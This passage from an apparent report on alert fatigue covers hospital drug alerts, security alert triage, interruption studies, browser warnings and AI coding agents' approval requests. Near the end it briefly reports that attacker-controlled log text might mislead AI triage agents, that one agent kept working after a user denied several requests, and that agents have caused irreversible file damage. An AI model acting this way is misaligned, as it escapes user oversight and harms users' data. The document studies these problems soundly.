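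Removing an unneeded alert still saves time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where interruptive alerts fired 53,106 times a month on the wards and took about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is roughly five seconds per alert, so the time saved is modest unless the interruption also disrupts the work around it.

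### Whether people respond better to the remaining alerts

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts that its database rated "intermediate" and kept those rated "severe." *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after, each with about 240,000 medication orders.

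The share of orders that set off at least one alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Clinicians accepted the alerts, by erasing the order, in 5.3% of those cases before the change and 7.4% after it. This is a relative increase of 40%, but clinicians still overrode the alerts in more than 90% of cases.

By these figures, the number of orders clinicians erased in response to alerts fell from about 3,280 in the first period to 2,910 in the second. The study didn't measure patient outcomes, so nobody knows how many of the roughly 370 extra erasures in the first period protected a patient. It also had no way to identify orders that clinicians erased and then placed again.

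A window could contain several alerts, so a clinician who erased the order might have been responding to any of them. The researchers therefore also examined orders with exactly one alert.

| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 398 (2.1%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 1,429 (7.7%) | 23,290 | 1,799 (7.7%) |
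| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 486 (21.4%) | 2,199 | 394 (17.9%) |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this could have happened without any clinician changing their behavior, because removing alerts that are accepted less often raises the average. The researchers couldn't separate severe from intermediate alerts in the first period. Suppose about 4,461 of the earlier alerts were severe and clinicians accepted 3.9% of them, as they did later. They would have accepted 175 severe alerts and 223 of the other 14,756 (1.5%), which gives the 2.1% average in the table.

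The duplicate and allergy alerts are a better test of fatigue because the hospital didn't change them. If so many interaction warnings had been tiring clinicians, they should have accepted more duplicate and allergy alerts once most of those warnings were gone. Acceptance of duplicate alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. The comparison is imperfect because some of the later duplicate alerts would not have been counted before the change, when they would have shared a window with an intermediate interaction alert. There was also no comparison hospital, and five months may be too short to undo habits that clinicians had formed over a decade with the same software.

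The Baltimore researchers cite earlier work in which two hospitals reduced their alerts and saw no change in the percentage accepted. Two other studies they cite found no association between the number of alerts and acceptance. The researchers also describe a proposal to limit QT alerts to the drugs best known for lengthening the QT interval. This would not have improved precision, and the alerts would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk.

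Severity ratings are a crude guide to which alerts to remove, because much of the risk depends on the patient. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one interaction alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the interaction or it didn't matter for that patient. Software needs information about the patient to tell these cases apart. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* describes a children's hospital in Tennessee that cut interruptive interaction alerts by 40% by suppressing some and using data from patients' records to filter others.

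Clinicians can also have too few useful alerts. Some hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported fatigue when the software didn't warn them of something relevant and they had to search for it. One complained of needing six clicks to get one answer.

### Letting only the worst alerts interrupt

A hospital can keep its less important alerts but stop them from interrupting anyone. The usual method is to sort alerts by severity, so that doctors must respond to the most severe ones but can ignore the rest, which appear as passive notices. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* recommends limiting interruptive alerts to severe dangers that the software can identify with high specificity.

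The study most often cited in favor of reducing the number of alerts is *Improving Acceptance of Computerized Prescribing Alerts in Ambulatory Care* (2006). Shah, Seger and colleagues chose a selective set of drug alerts for 31 medical practices in the Boston area and let only the most serious ones interrupt clinicians. Over six months the software produced 18,115 alerts, 71% of which did not interrupt. Clinicians accepted 67% of the 5,182 that did.

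The 67% acceptance rate is far above the rates in most other studies, but it excludes the passive alerts. The study also had no earlier period or other group of practices for comparison, so serious warnings might have had a high acceptance rate in these practices under the old design too.

*A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* reports an even better result but also lacks a comparison period. Pharmacists at a 2,600-bed hospital wrote rules for 150 widely used and error-prone drugs, and over 18 months doctors overrode only 15% of 18,666 alerts. Because the rules covered only those drugs, the low override rate doesn't show how many dangerous orders for other drugs went through without a warning.

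In *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared a year of records from two academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. One hospital sorted its alerts into tiers and the other showed them all the same way. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other.

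*Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites these two figures as support for tiers. But the hospital with tiers used hard stops for its most severe alerts, meaning the software blocked the order. Full acceptance was therefore a result of the design, not evidence of attention. The result for moderately severe alerts is more informative, because clinicians could override those at both hospitals. They accepted 29% at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. Tiers may explain the gap, but so may any other difference between the hospitals, since neither changed its system during the study.

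A later review, *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019), found less support for tiers. Across 39 articles on different designs of medication alert, tiers did not appear to increase acceptance. The review excluded hard stops. It also excluded studies that changed a whole alert system but reported acceptance only for the most urgent alerts, because researchers might have chosen the most flattering result. However, it compared designs across different hospitals, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from tiers.

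### Sending alerts to pharmacists

Sending alerts to a pharmacist, who contacts the prescriber if necessary, was the one change that appeared to raise acceptance in Hussain and colleagues' review. Prescribers followed the advice 39% of the time in the 15 systems that interrupted them and 62% of the time in the seven that did not. But only four of those seven used pharmacists. Two sent advice by fax or mail, and one waited for the prescriber to request a check.

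Hussain and colleagues suggest three reasons why prescribers respond better to pharmacists: pharmacists can be polite, doctors are used to consulting them about drugs, and pharmacists filter out irrelevant alerts before contacting the prescriber.

This filtering makes acceptance rates hard to compare. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers accepted 79% of pharmacists' recommendations and 12% of the software's own alerts. The pharmacists made so few recommendations that treatment changed after only about 2.5% of the overrides they reviewed. No one knows how prescribers would have responded to software that selected cases equally well.

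Sending alerts to pharmacists can still be worthwhile because it spares prescribers most of the interruptions without deleting the alerts. *Development and implementation of “Check of Medication Appropriateness” (CMA)* describes a hospital service in which pharmacists checked 39,481 alerts over 18 months, apart from one type that the software handled automatically. They sent the prescriber an electronic note in 7% of cases and followed a note with a phone call in another 1.6%.

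Someone still had to read about 72 alerts a day to find the six or so that the prescriber needed to know about. Pharmacists can tire of this work too. Drug Topics (2026), a trade magazine, reports on a study in which excessive alerts with little clinical relevance frustrated pharmacists. Real problems are also easier to miss because they are rare among the alerts pharmacists review.

### Effects on patients

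The best evidence that fewer alerts can make patients safer comes from intensive care units in the Netherlands. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) tested software that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. Nine units switched to it one after another in random order (a stepped-wedge trial), so researchers could compare units that had switched with units that hadn't while accounting for changes over time.

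In the trial of 9,887 patients, the tailored alerts reduced the number of high-risk drug combinations that patients received, relative to total drug doses, by 12% (confidence interval 5% to 18%). Patients also spent less time in intensive care, according to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review that includes the trial.

The trial measured which drugs patients received, so a doctor couldn't improve the result just by clicking a different button. But only five of the nine units had been using interaction alerts beforehand. The trial introduced them in the other four, so the 12% combines the effect of adding alerts with the effect of changing existing ones.

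The review covers 69 studies of alerts shown at the moment of prescribing, found mainly through searches up to September 2023. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them. Eleven studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. In one of the other four, surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged shorter courses of antibiotics, although the researchers considered the increase acceptable.

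Most of the studies fell short of the reviewers' quality criteria, and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. The review also covers whether alerts improve care, so it doesn't establish what happens when a hospital removes some of them, but it does help identify which types are worth keeping. Where the reviewers could separate the effects, alerts based on laboratory results improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies, and interaction alerts did so in 5 of 10.

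### Grouping and ranking security alerts

Security teams can shorten a queue without discarding any alerts by grouping related ones. Software combines alerts that involve the same machine, user or outside address within a short time into one case. In the 2021 attack on the supercomputing center in Illinois, one server set off 1,101 alerts. Grouping by machine would have put them all in a single case, and their number would have helped to show that something was wrong.

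Grouping alerts into cases can lower precision. Three attacks caused all 1,114 of the true alerts that Yang and colleagues counted at that center, so grouping would have reduced the number of true items in the queue by a factor of about 370. Unless false alerts form groups just as large, true cases make up a smaller share of the queue than true alerts did. Grouping also makes mistakes more serious, because an analyst who wrongly dismisses a case dismisses every alert in it.

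Other systems rank alerts by their context. *NoDoze* (Hassan et al., 2019), one of the best known, reconstructs the chain of events around each alert, such as which program opened a file and what started that program. It scores each step by how rarely similar events have occurred in the organization, then combines the scores along the chain. A series of rare steps is more suspicious than a single one, which may be harmless. Alerts at the end of routine chains go to the bottom of the list.

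The researchers tested NoDoze on 364 alerts at NEC Labs America. It consistently ranked true alerts above false ones, and with a cutoff score it reduced false alarms by 84%. They estimated that this would save analysts more than 90 hours a week. The test was small, and its true alerts can cover only a few kinds of attack. An intruder who uses common programs and follows ordinary working habits might produce a chain of events that looks routine.

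Newer systems learn from analysts' past decisions. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) describe one in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*. It predicts which alerts an analyst would dismiss and closes them automatically. In a working security center, it reduced the alerts shown to analysts by 61% over six months, with a reported false negative rate of 1.36%.

These results come from the system's developers and need independent confirmation, but they include both the 61% reduction in alerts and an estimate of the threats removed with them. A buyer needs both figures to judge a product. The 1.36% estimate may be too low, because a model trained on analysts' decisions can learn their mistakes. If the same decisions are used to test the model, closing an alert about a real attack counts as correct when analysts dismissed it too. In Moosmann and colleagues' exercise, analysts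 dismissed real problems four times out of 24.

Besides predicting a decision, language models can look up the logs behind an alert and write an explanation of why it seems harmless. Systems such as *CORTEX* divide this work among several AI agents. An analyst can check a written explanation more easily than a score. But attackers control some of the text in those logs, such as file names and web requests, and may be able to use it to mislead the model. A fall in false positives is only one of the same two figures needed to judge these systems.

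### What a filter can lose

A filter that works on existing alerts can't catch a danger the detector missed, and it may remove some true alerts. If a detector catches 70% of attacks and a filter keeps 90% of the true alerts, the two together catch 63%. A filter with extra information, such as a patient's test results, can remove many more false alerts for each true one it loses, but it still can't catch more than the detector does.

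A filter that closes some real alerts may still help people find more dangers, if they had too many alerts to investigate without it. Suppose a security team gets 1,000 alerts a day, of which ten are real, and installs a filter that closes 60% of the false alerts and 10% of the real ones. Suppose too that the team picks alerts at random and recognizes every real threat it investigates.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
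|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the queue | 1,000 | 405 |
| Real threats in the queue | 10 | 9 |
| Precision | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Threats found if the team can investigate 300 alerts | 3 | 6.7 |
| Threats found if the team can investigate 1,000 alerts | 10 | 9 |

The filter keeps 90% of real alerts and 40% of false ones, so the ratio of real to false alerts rises by a factor of 2.25. A team with time for 300 alerts finds more than twice as many threats, but a team that could already investigate every alert finds one fewer each day.

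The filter helps a team that would otherwise investigate fewer than 900 of the 1,000 alerts and hurts one that would investigate more. In general, if a filter keeps a larger share of the real alerts than of all alerts, it helps whenever the share of real alerts it keeps is larger than the share of the queue that people would have investigated without it. Most overloaded teams would pass this test easily. The test assumes that the threats are equally serious and that the filter's mistakes are spread evenly. A filter that loses 10% of threats on average might lose every attack of one kind, and an attacker who discovered this could use that method repeatedly.

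The team can't see these losses in its own results. Its queue is shorter, its precision has doubled and it finds more threats than before, but one of the 595 alerts that the filter closes each day is a real threat. The team could look for these missed threats by investigating a random sample of closed alerts. If it can handle 300 alerts a day, checking 50 closed ones would take a sixth of its time and uncover a missed threat about once every 12 days.

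The number of medication alerts is a poor guide to what a system misses. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* cites tests in which American hospital systems prevented 61.6% of simulated drug injuries in 2016, up from 54% in 2009. In a separate test, alerts fired for 89% of orders that were safe according to guidelines. A hospital that sees only the many false alerts could easily assume that its system catches nearly everything.

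Machine learning can make such losses harder to notice. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* describes several projects that train models to refine medication alerts, including some that predict how doctors will respond. A filter that hides the alerts doctors usually override would remove many useless allergy warnings. It could also have hidden the kidney warnings at Nanji's hospital, where reviewers judged only 2% of the overrides of those warnings appropriate. The override rate would have fallen even though patients with weak kidneys had lost a warning that doctors should have heeded.

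Saiyed and colleagues recommend running new drug alerts silently at first, so that the software records when each alert would have fired but shows it to no one. A similar trial could test a filter before it hides anything. The filter would mark the alerts it would remove while people continued to see all of them, and reviewers would later count the real threats among the marked ones. If the filter would hide one real threat a day, as in the example, a month would be enough for a rough estimate. At the supercomputing center, which recorded 11 successful attacks in four years, getting that estimate could take decades.

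## Choosing when and how to interrupt

An alert that gets through filtering still interrupts someone's work. How disruptive it is depends on what they are doing when it arrives, how soon they have to respond and how hard it is to dismiss.

### What an interruption costs

A person resuming an interrupted task has to remember where she left off. In Altmann and Trafton's (2002) influential model, every goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active goal determines what a person does next. A suspended goal loses activation, so newer goals can displace it. Rehearsing the goal before switching tasks makes it easier to recall, as does a cue such as a half-completed form on the screen.

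The model implies that a few seconds' notice should help, because people can use the time to memorize their next step. Experiments by Trafton and colleagues (2003) and by Hodgetts and Jones (2003) found that people resumed a task faster after such a warning. However, McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, cites Gillie and Broadbent's finding that letting people review their work before an interruption did not necessarily help them resume it. Gillie and Broadbent thought that complex interruptions, or ones resembling the original task, interfered with memory.

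Sometimes people never return to an interrupted task. McFarlane describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit that stopped its preflight checks when an air traffic controller called with new taxiing instructions and a wind warning. The crew did not resume the checklist, took off without setting the wing flaps, and crashed.

Westbrook and colleagues (2010) observed 98 nurses preparing and giving 4,271 doses of medicine during ordinary work at two Australian hospitals. Each interruption was associated with a 12.7% relative increase in clinical errors, such as giving the wrong dose. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four. Difficult patients or chaotic shifts could explain some of this association, since they may cause both interruptions and mistakes. The study also covered interruptions of all kinds, so it doesn't show how much software alerts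 in particular affect errors.

How much an interruption disrupts work probably varies a great deal. One study McFarlane reviews found that interruptions improved performance on simple tasks and worsened it on complex ones. A warning about the drug a doctor is ordering concerns the task she is already doing, so she may lose little time getting back to it. A vaccine reminder that appears when she opens a record to check a blood test gives her a second task, and she could forget to check the test.

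### Four ways to time an interruption

McFarlane distinguishes four methods of coordinating interruptions. An immediate interruption requires attention at once, as an interruptive drug alert does. With a negotiated interruption, the system signals that something is waiting and the person decides when to deal with it, as a security analyst chooses when to open an alert in her queue. A mediated interruption goes through an intermediary, such as a pharmacist or software that estimates how busy the person is. Scheduled interruptions come at fixed times, such as a list of alerts that a doctor reviews every afternoon.

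He compared the methods in an experiment with 36 volunteers. They played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers back and forth to catch people jumping from a building. Each jumper had to bounce in three different places to survive. Meanwhile, the volunteers had to match shapes or colors in a series of puzzles. The game kept running while a puzzle hid it. Each trial lasted four and a half minutes and contained 59 jumpers and 80 puzzles. After about an hour of practice, every volunteer did two trials with each method and two with each task alone.

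The immediate version showed each puzzle as soon as it was due. The negotiated version announced each puzzle with a brief flash, and players pressed a key when they wanted to start. The mediated version usually held puzzles back while several jumpers were on the screen, and the scheduled version showed the accumulated puzzles every 25 seconds. The table lists the best and worst methods on several measures. Where it lists two methods together, the difference between them was not statistically significant.

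| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpers saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Fewest switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Fewest wrong answers to puzzles | All except immediate | Immediate |
| Most puzzles completed | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Puzzles completed soonest | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Players' preference | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

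McFarlane prints one player's scores as an example. This player saved 80 of 118 jumpers without interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 with immediate ones, 46 with mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones.

McFarlane concluded that negotiation was the best method overall, unless even small delays in handling the interruption are critical. Players who controlled the timing did better at the game but left more puzzles unfinished. If the puzzles had been warnings about patients, the unfinished ones could have mattered more than the better game score.

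Negotiation also let players return to the game after any puzzle, while the other three methods required them to clear every waiting puzzle first. Some of negotiation's benefit may therefore have come from being able to stop rather than from choosing when to start.

Scheduling was at a particular disadvantage because about seven puzzles accumulated every 25 seconds on average, and jumpers kept falling unseen while the player solved them. A half-written prescription doesn't get worse during an interruption, so batching alerts might work better for a doctor than it did in this game. The puzzles also arrived every 3.4 seconds on average, far more often than alerts do on a ward. All of them were worth solving, so the results don't show which method would best help people tell true alerts from false ones.

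Of the 36 players, 17 ranked negotiation first among the four methods, but nine ranked it third or last. Most players did better at the game with the method they preferred after trying all four. What they said beforehand about how well they handled interruptions did not predict their performance. McFarlane thought this was most likely because people can't judge this ability in themselves, though the questions may have been poor. A hospital that lets staff choose how they receive alerts would do better to have them try the options first.

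### Waiting for a natural break

The mediated version of the game was designed to interrupt players at good moments. Players did not save a statistically detectable number of additional jumpers compared with immediate interruption, but they used fewer keystrokes per jumper saved. The rule for choosing moments was crude because it only counted the jumpers on the screen. The game also interrupted players at busy moments if too many puzzles were waiting.

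People can be better judges of when to be interrupted. McFarlane noticed that some players in the negotiated version could keep track of the hidden game in their heads. They moved the stretcher-bearers to where the next jumper would land, solved one puzzle and returned in time to catch the jumper. Others waited until the screen was nearly empty and then worked through all the puzzles, losing track of anyone who jumped in the meantime.

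Experiments with ordinary computer tasks have found larger benefits from waiting for a break. Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interruptions in the middle of a task with the same interruptions between tasks. People interrupted in the middle took 3% to 27% longer to complete their tasks, made twice as many errors and found the interruptions more annoying. Iqbal and Bailey (2008) built software that held notifications until it detected a break in people's work. People were less frustrated and reacted faster than when notifications appeared immediately. An exploratory study in *A framework for context-sensitive coordination of human interruptions in human-computer interaction* also found that people resumed their main task faster when software took the circumstances of an interruption into account.

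A break in the work may come too late for some alerts. A doctor who is prescribing might have a natural break between closing one patient's record and opening the next. If a drug warning waits until then, she has already placed the order and has to reopen the record to change it. But a reminder about a vaccine due this year is just as useful at that point.

### Weighing the delay against the disruption

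Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) turned this tradeoff into a rule for computer notifications in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*: interrupt when the expected cost of delay exceeds the cost of the interruption. For an alert about a possible danger, a simple version is:

interrupt now if p × D > C

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, D is the extra harm if the person learns of a real danger later instead of now, and C is the harm done by interrupting her now. D and C must be measured in the same unit.

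Suppose a nurse needs ten more minutes to prepare a complicated medicine when software detects a possible problem with another patient. There is a 6% chance that the problem is real. If it is, a ten-minute delay would do as much harm as losing 40 minutes of the nurse's time. Interrupting her now would do as much harm as losing three minutes, including an allowance for the risk of a mistake with the medicine. The expected harm from waiting is 0.06 × 40, or 2.4 minutes. This is less than three, so under the rule the software should wait.

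But the alert will still interrupt her when she finishes. If that costs one minute, waiting costs 3.4 minutes in total and interrupting now costs three, so the alert should appear now after all. The comparison should use the difference between the two interruption costs:

interrupt now if p × D > C(now) − C(later)

The simple version is correct only if the later interruption adds no burden, as might be true of a passive notice the nurse would read anyway.

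Dividing both sides by D gives the precision an alert needs to justify an immediate interruption. In this example, the required precision is (3 − 1) ÷ 40, or 5%. If the nurse were one minute from finishing and the harm grew steadily with time, D would be four minutes and the required precision would be 50%. Even a fairly reliable alert should usually wait if a break is that close.

The rule is hard to apply because a hospital would have to decide how many minutes of a nurse's time equal a given risk to a patient, and its software would have to predict when her next break will come. The rule also doesn't account for the possibility that a false alert makes the nurse slower to respond to the next one. Delaying the false alert by ten minutes wouldn't prevent this, so this effect matters more for deciding whether to show an alert than when to show it.

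### Making an alert hard to dismiss

Alerts can also be more or less forceful. In 2006, a team led by Brian Strom at the University of Pennsylvania began a trial of an alert against prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, this "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

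The team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either this alert or the existing procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not place the order again within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the new-alert group and 20 of 148 (14%) in the other.

The university's review board ended the trial after about six months because the new alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it promptly, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people."

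The trial's measure of success could not detect this problem. The trial counted an alert as successful if the doctor did not place the order again within ten minutes, even if she had given up on a drug her patient urgently needed. The 100% acceptance of hard stops in Paterno and colleagues' study has the same weakness.

If clinicians with the new alert had behaved like the other group, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. They therefore dropped about 85 extra orders, with one known delay for every 21 or so. Whether this was a good trade depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, which comparing orders can't establish. Strom called this combination one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter," but even it is sometimes the right treatment. He said some 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still received both drugs, and gave HIV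 patients as an example of when this could be justified.

Requiring a response without blocking the order was less effective. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested such an alert for patients prescribed both warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers. The alert changed prescribing no more than a commercial alert that required no response.

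### An accurate alert that did not help patients

Acute kidney injury is a sudden decline in how well the kidneys filter the blood. It has no distinctive symptoms and doctors often miss it, so many hospitals have introduced alerts for it. Wilson, Martin and colleagues tested one at six American hospitals (*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, 2021). Software randomly assigned 6,030 patients with the condition to have an alert or not. The alert was a window that appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's record. Agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis silenced the alert for that clinician for 48 hours.

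Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have the condition, because of laboratory errors, so the alert's precision was 99.8%. Yet within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% of the others had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe injury. The difference is well within what chance would produce.

Clinicians did notice the alert. They recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% of the others, and were slightly more likely to order intravenous fluids. But the alert did not say what to change for a particular patient, and kidney injury has many causes and no standard treatment. An alert can have high statistical precision and still not tell people anything they can use. In a later trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues aimed the alerts at drugs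 that might be making the injury worse. Clinicians stopped those drugs more often, but the trial did not establish that patients did better overall.

The most worrying result of the first trial came from two hospitals that did not train doctors.

| Deaths within 14 days | With alert | Without alert |
|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
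| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Researchers who can choose how to divide their data are more likely to find a striking difference by chance. Because the overall death rates were equal, any division that shows more deaths with the alert in one group of hospitals must show fewer in the other. The teaching hospitals had slightly fewer deaths with the alert, but that difference was not statistically significant.

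Other evidence makes the result harder to dismiss. After adjusting for differences between patients, the increase in risk at the non-teaching hospitals was still 58%, down from 82%. In the two years before the trial, the death rate there had been 8.6%, the same as among the trial patients without alerts. The researchers found no explanation in extra fluids, other drugs or the number of other alerts clinicians received. They suggest that the alert may have distracted clinicians from more important care or led them to give unnecessary treatment, but they describe the finding as a hypothesis for further research.

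The trial ran without patients' consent because the researchers and ethics boards assumed that an informational alert carried minimal risk. Wilson and colleagues concluded that this assumption was wrong. The evidence of harm is too uncertain to prove them right, but the trial undermines the idea that an accurate alert at worst wastes a few seconds.

### Why people heed some browser warnings

Web browsers also interrupt people, by covering a page with a warning that it may be dangerous. Early laboratory studies suggested that most people ignored such warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested this with more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during ordinary browsing. The table shows the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the site.

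| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a site posing as another to steal information) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings of five of the six kinds, whereas clinicians override most drug alerts.

Browser warnings differ from drug alerts in both volume and precision. Chrome installations that showed any malware warnings averaged fewer than three in about five weeks, and nearly all malware and phishing warnings are true. Certificate warnings are less reliable, because a browser usually can't tell an attacker intercepting the connection from a harmless mistake in the site's settings. Installations that showed any certificate warnings averaged fewer than four in the same period, yet users clicked through 70% of them. Volume is therefore unlikely to explain the click-throughs,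 unless a small minority of users saw most of the warnings. The click-throughs are more consistent with users reasoning that the warnings were unreliable and discounting them.

The large difference between the browsers' certificate warnings suggests that design matters as well, but the two rates are not fully comparable. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome warned again at every visit. Suppose someone leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. Akhawe and Felt point out that her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, even though she made the same choices. Chrome also did not let users bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, where they might have been more careful. That restriction could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. The Firefox figure also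 comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings, all shown to people testing early versions.

The most common certificate problem in Chrome was an issuer the browser didn't recognize. Users clicked through 82% of these warnings, compared with 57% of warnings about expired certificates, and they did so faster. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of warning fatigue. But an expired certificate is a change on a site that used to work, while a site with an unrecognized issuer produces the same warning at every visit, so regular visitors may have good reason to think the warning harmless.

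Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, found that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had never visited but responded less predictably when they already knew the site. Someone who has used a site safely for years has evidence against the warning, but an attacker may have taken over the site since her last visit.

Adding clicks did little to deter people. Dismissing a malware warning took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet Chrome's click-through rate was higher. About 85% of Firefox users who reached the last step of dismissing a certificate warning completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click as often as necessary, though a big enough obstacle might still stop them. The alert in Pennsylvania was evidently a big enough obstacle. Hiding information behind a link also had little effect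 on decisions, because hardly anyone clicked the link. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

Google's researchers then tried to improve Chrome's certificate warning. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested six designs across 130,754 warnings. Adding a picture made little difference, while imitating Firefox's warning lowered the click-through rate but closed only part of the gap between the two browsers. *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) describes a redesign that did better by making the safe choice a prominent button and the unsafe one hard to find. Nearly 30% more of all users stayed away from the site, but the redesign did not achieve the researchers' other aim of helping people understand the warning. Users who follow a warning without understanding it will also turn back when it is false, so the new design probably kept more people away from harmless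 sites too.

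## What people do when an AI agent asks for approval

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to find out why her program crashes. After reading some files, the agent shows her a command that would install a missing component and asks her to allow or deny it. Like an interruptive drug warning, this approval request halts the work until she responds. Approving the action is like overriding an alert, and denying it is like canceling the order. If the action is harmless, approving it is like an appropriate override. The precision of approval requests is the share that involve an action the user should stop. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions shown to a person that the person stops.

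The comparison is imperfect, because a drug warning points to a specific problem, while an approval request usually gives the user no reason for suspicion. Most requests are triggered by a broad type of action, such as running a command or changing a file. Their precision is therefore close to the base rate of harmful actions of that type, which is presumably low. Products also differ in which types need approval. Of the six coding agents compared in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), three ask before changing a file in the user's project with their built-in tools, and the other three make the change without asking.

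Like a security analyst, the user has to judge an action she didn't choose. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request shows the command but not what it will do. Their example is a routine command that builds a program from its source code. If the project includes a malicious component, the build could copy the user's private login key, but the request would look the same as usual, so even a user who read it carefully would approve it.

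Denying a request delays a task the user wants done, and the agent can still look for another way to reach the same goal, whereas a doctor who cancels a drug order has stopped it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with OpenAI's Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limits those refusals were meant to set.

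Mistaken approvals can do serious harm. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Of those with a known outcome, 40% involved irreversible damage, such as the loss of personal files without a backup. People tend to post about their worst experiences, so the reports don't show how often such harm occurs.

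### What a 97% approval rate means

The largest body of usage data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In March 2026, users were approving 93% of its requests to run commands or change files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were much more likely to reject the agent's plans for how to do a task, turning down 39% of them.

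Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve requests by reflex, but it also says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, a high approval rate, like a high override rate, proves little about whether people are paying attention. If three requests in 100 were harmful, a user who rejected only those three would still approve 97%.

The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't prove that users became less attentive either. The agent may have proposed fewer bad actions as the models improved. Users who disliked the interruptions could also turn them off, which changes the group who still see requests. Anthropic gives no counts for either percentage, so it's unclear whether it calculated them the same way.

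The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. A user can reject a plan because she prefers a different approach, even if nothing in it is dangerous. Unwanted plans are probably far more common than dangerous commands, so even a perfectly attentive user would reject plans more often. The 39% does show that users are willing to object when they have an opinion about what the agent proposes.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find the requests a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (text instructions to the computer) run without approval. Many of these rules cover programs such as Python that can run almost any code, so they come close to a blanket approval. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive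 sessions start with the checks turned off, and these are not counted in the 97% because they produce no requests to approve.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

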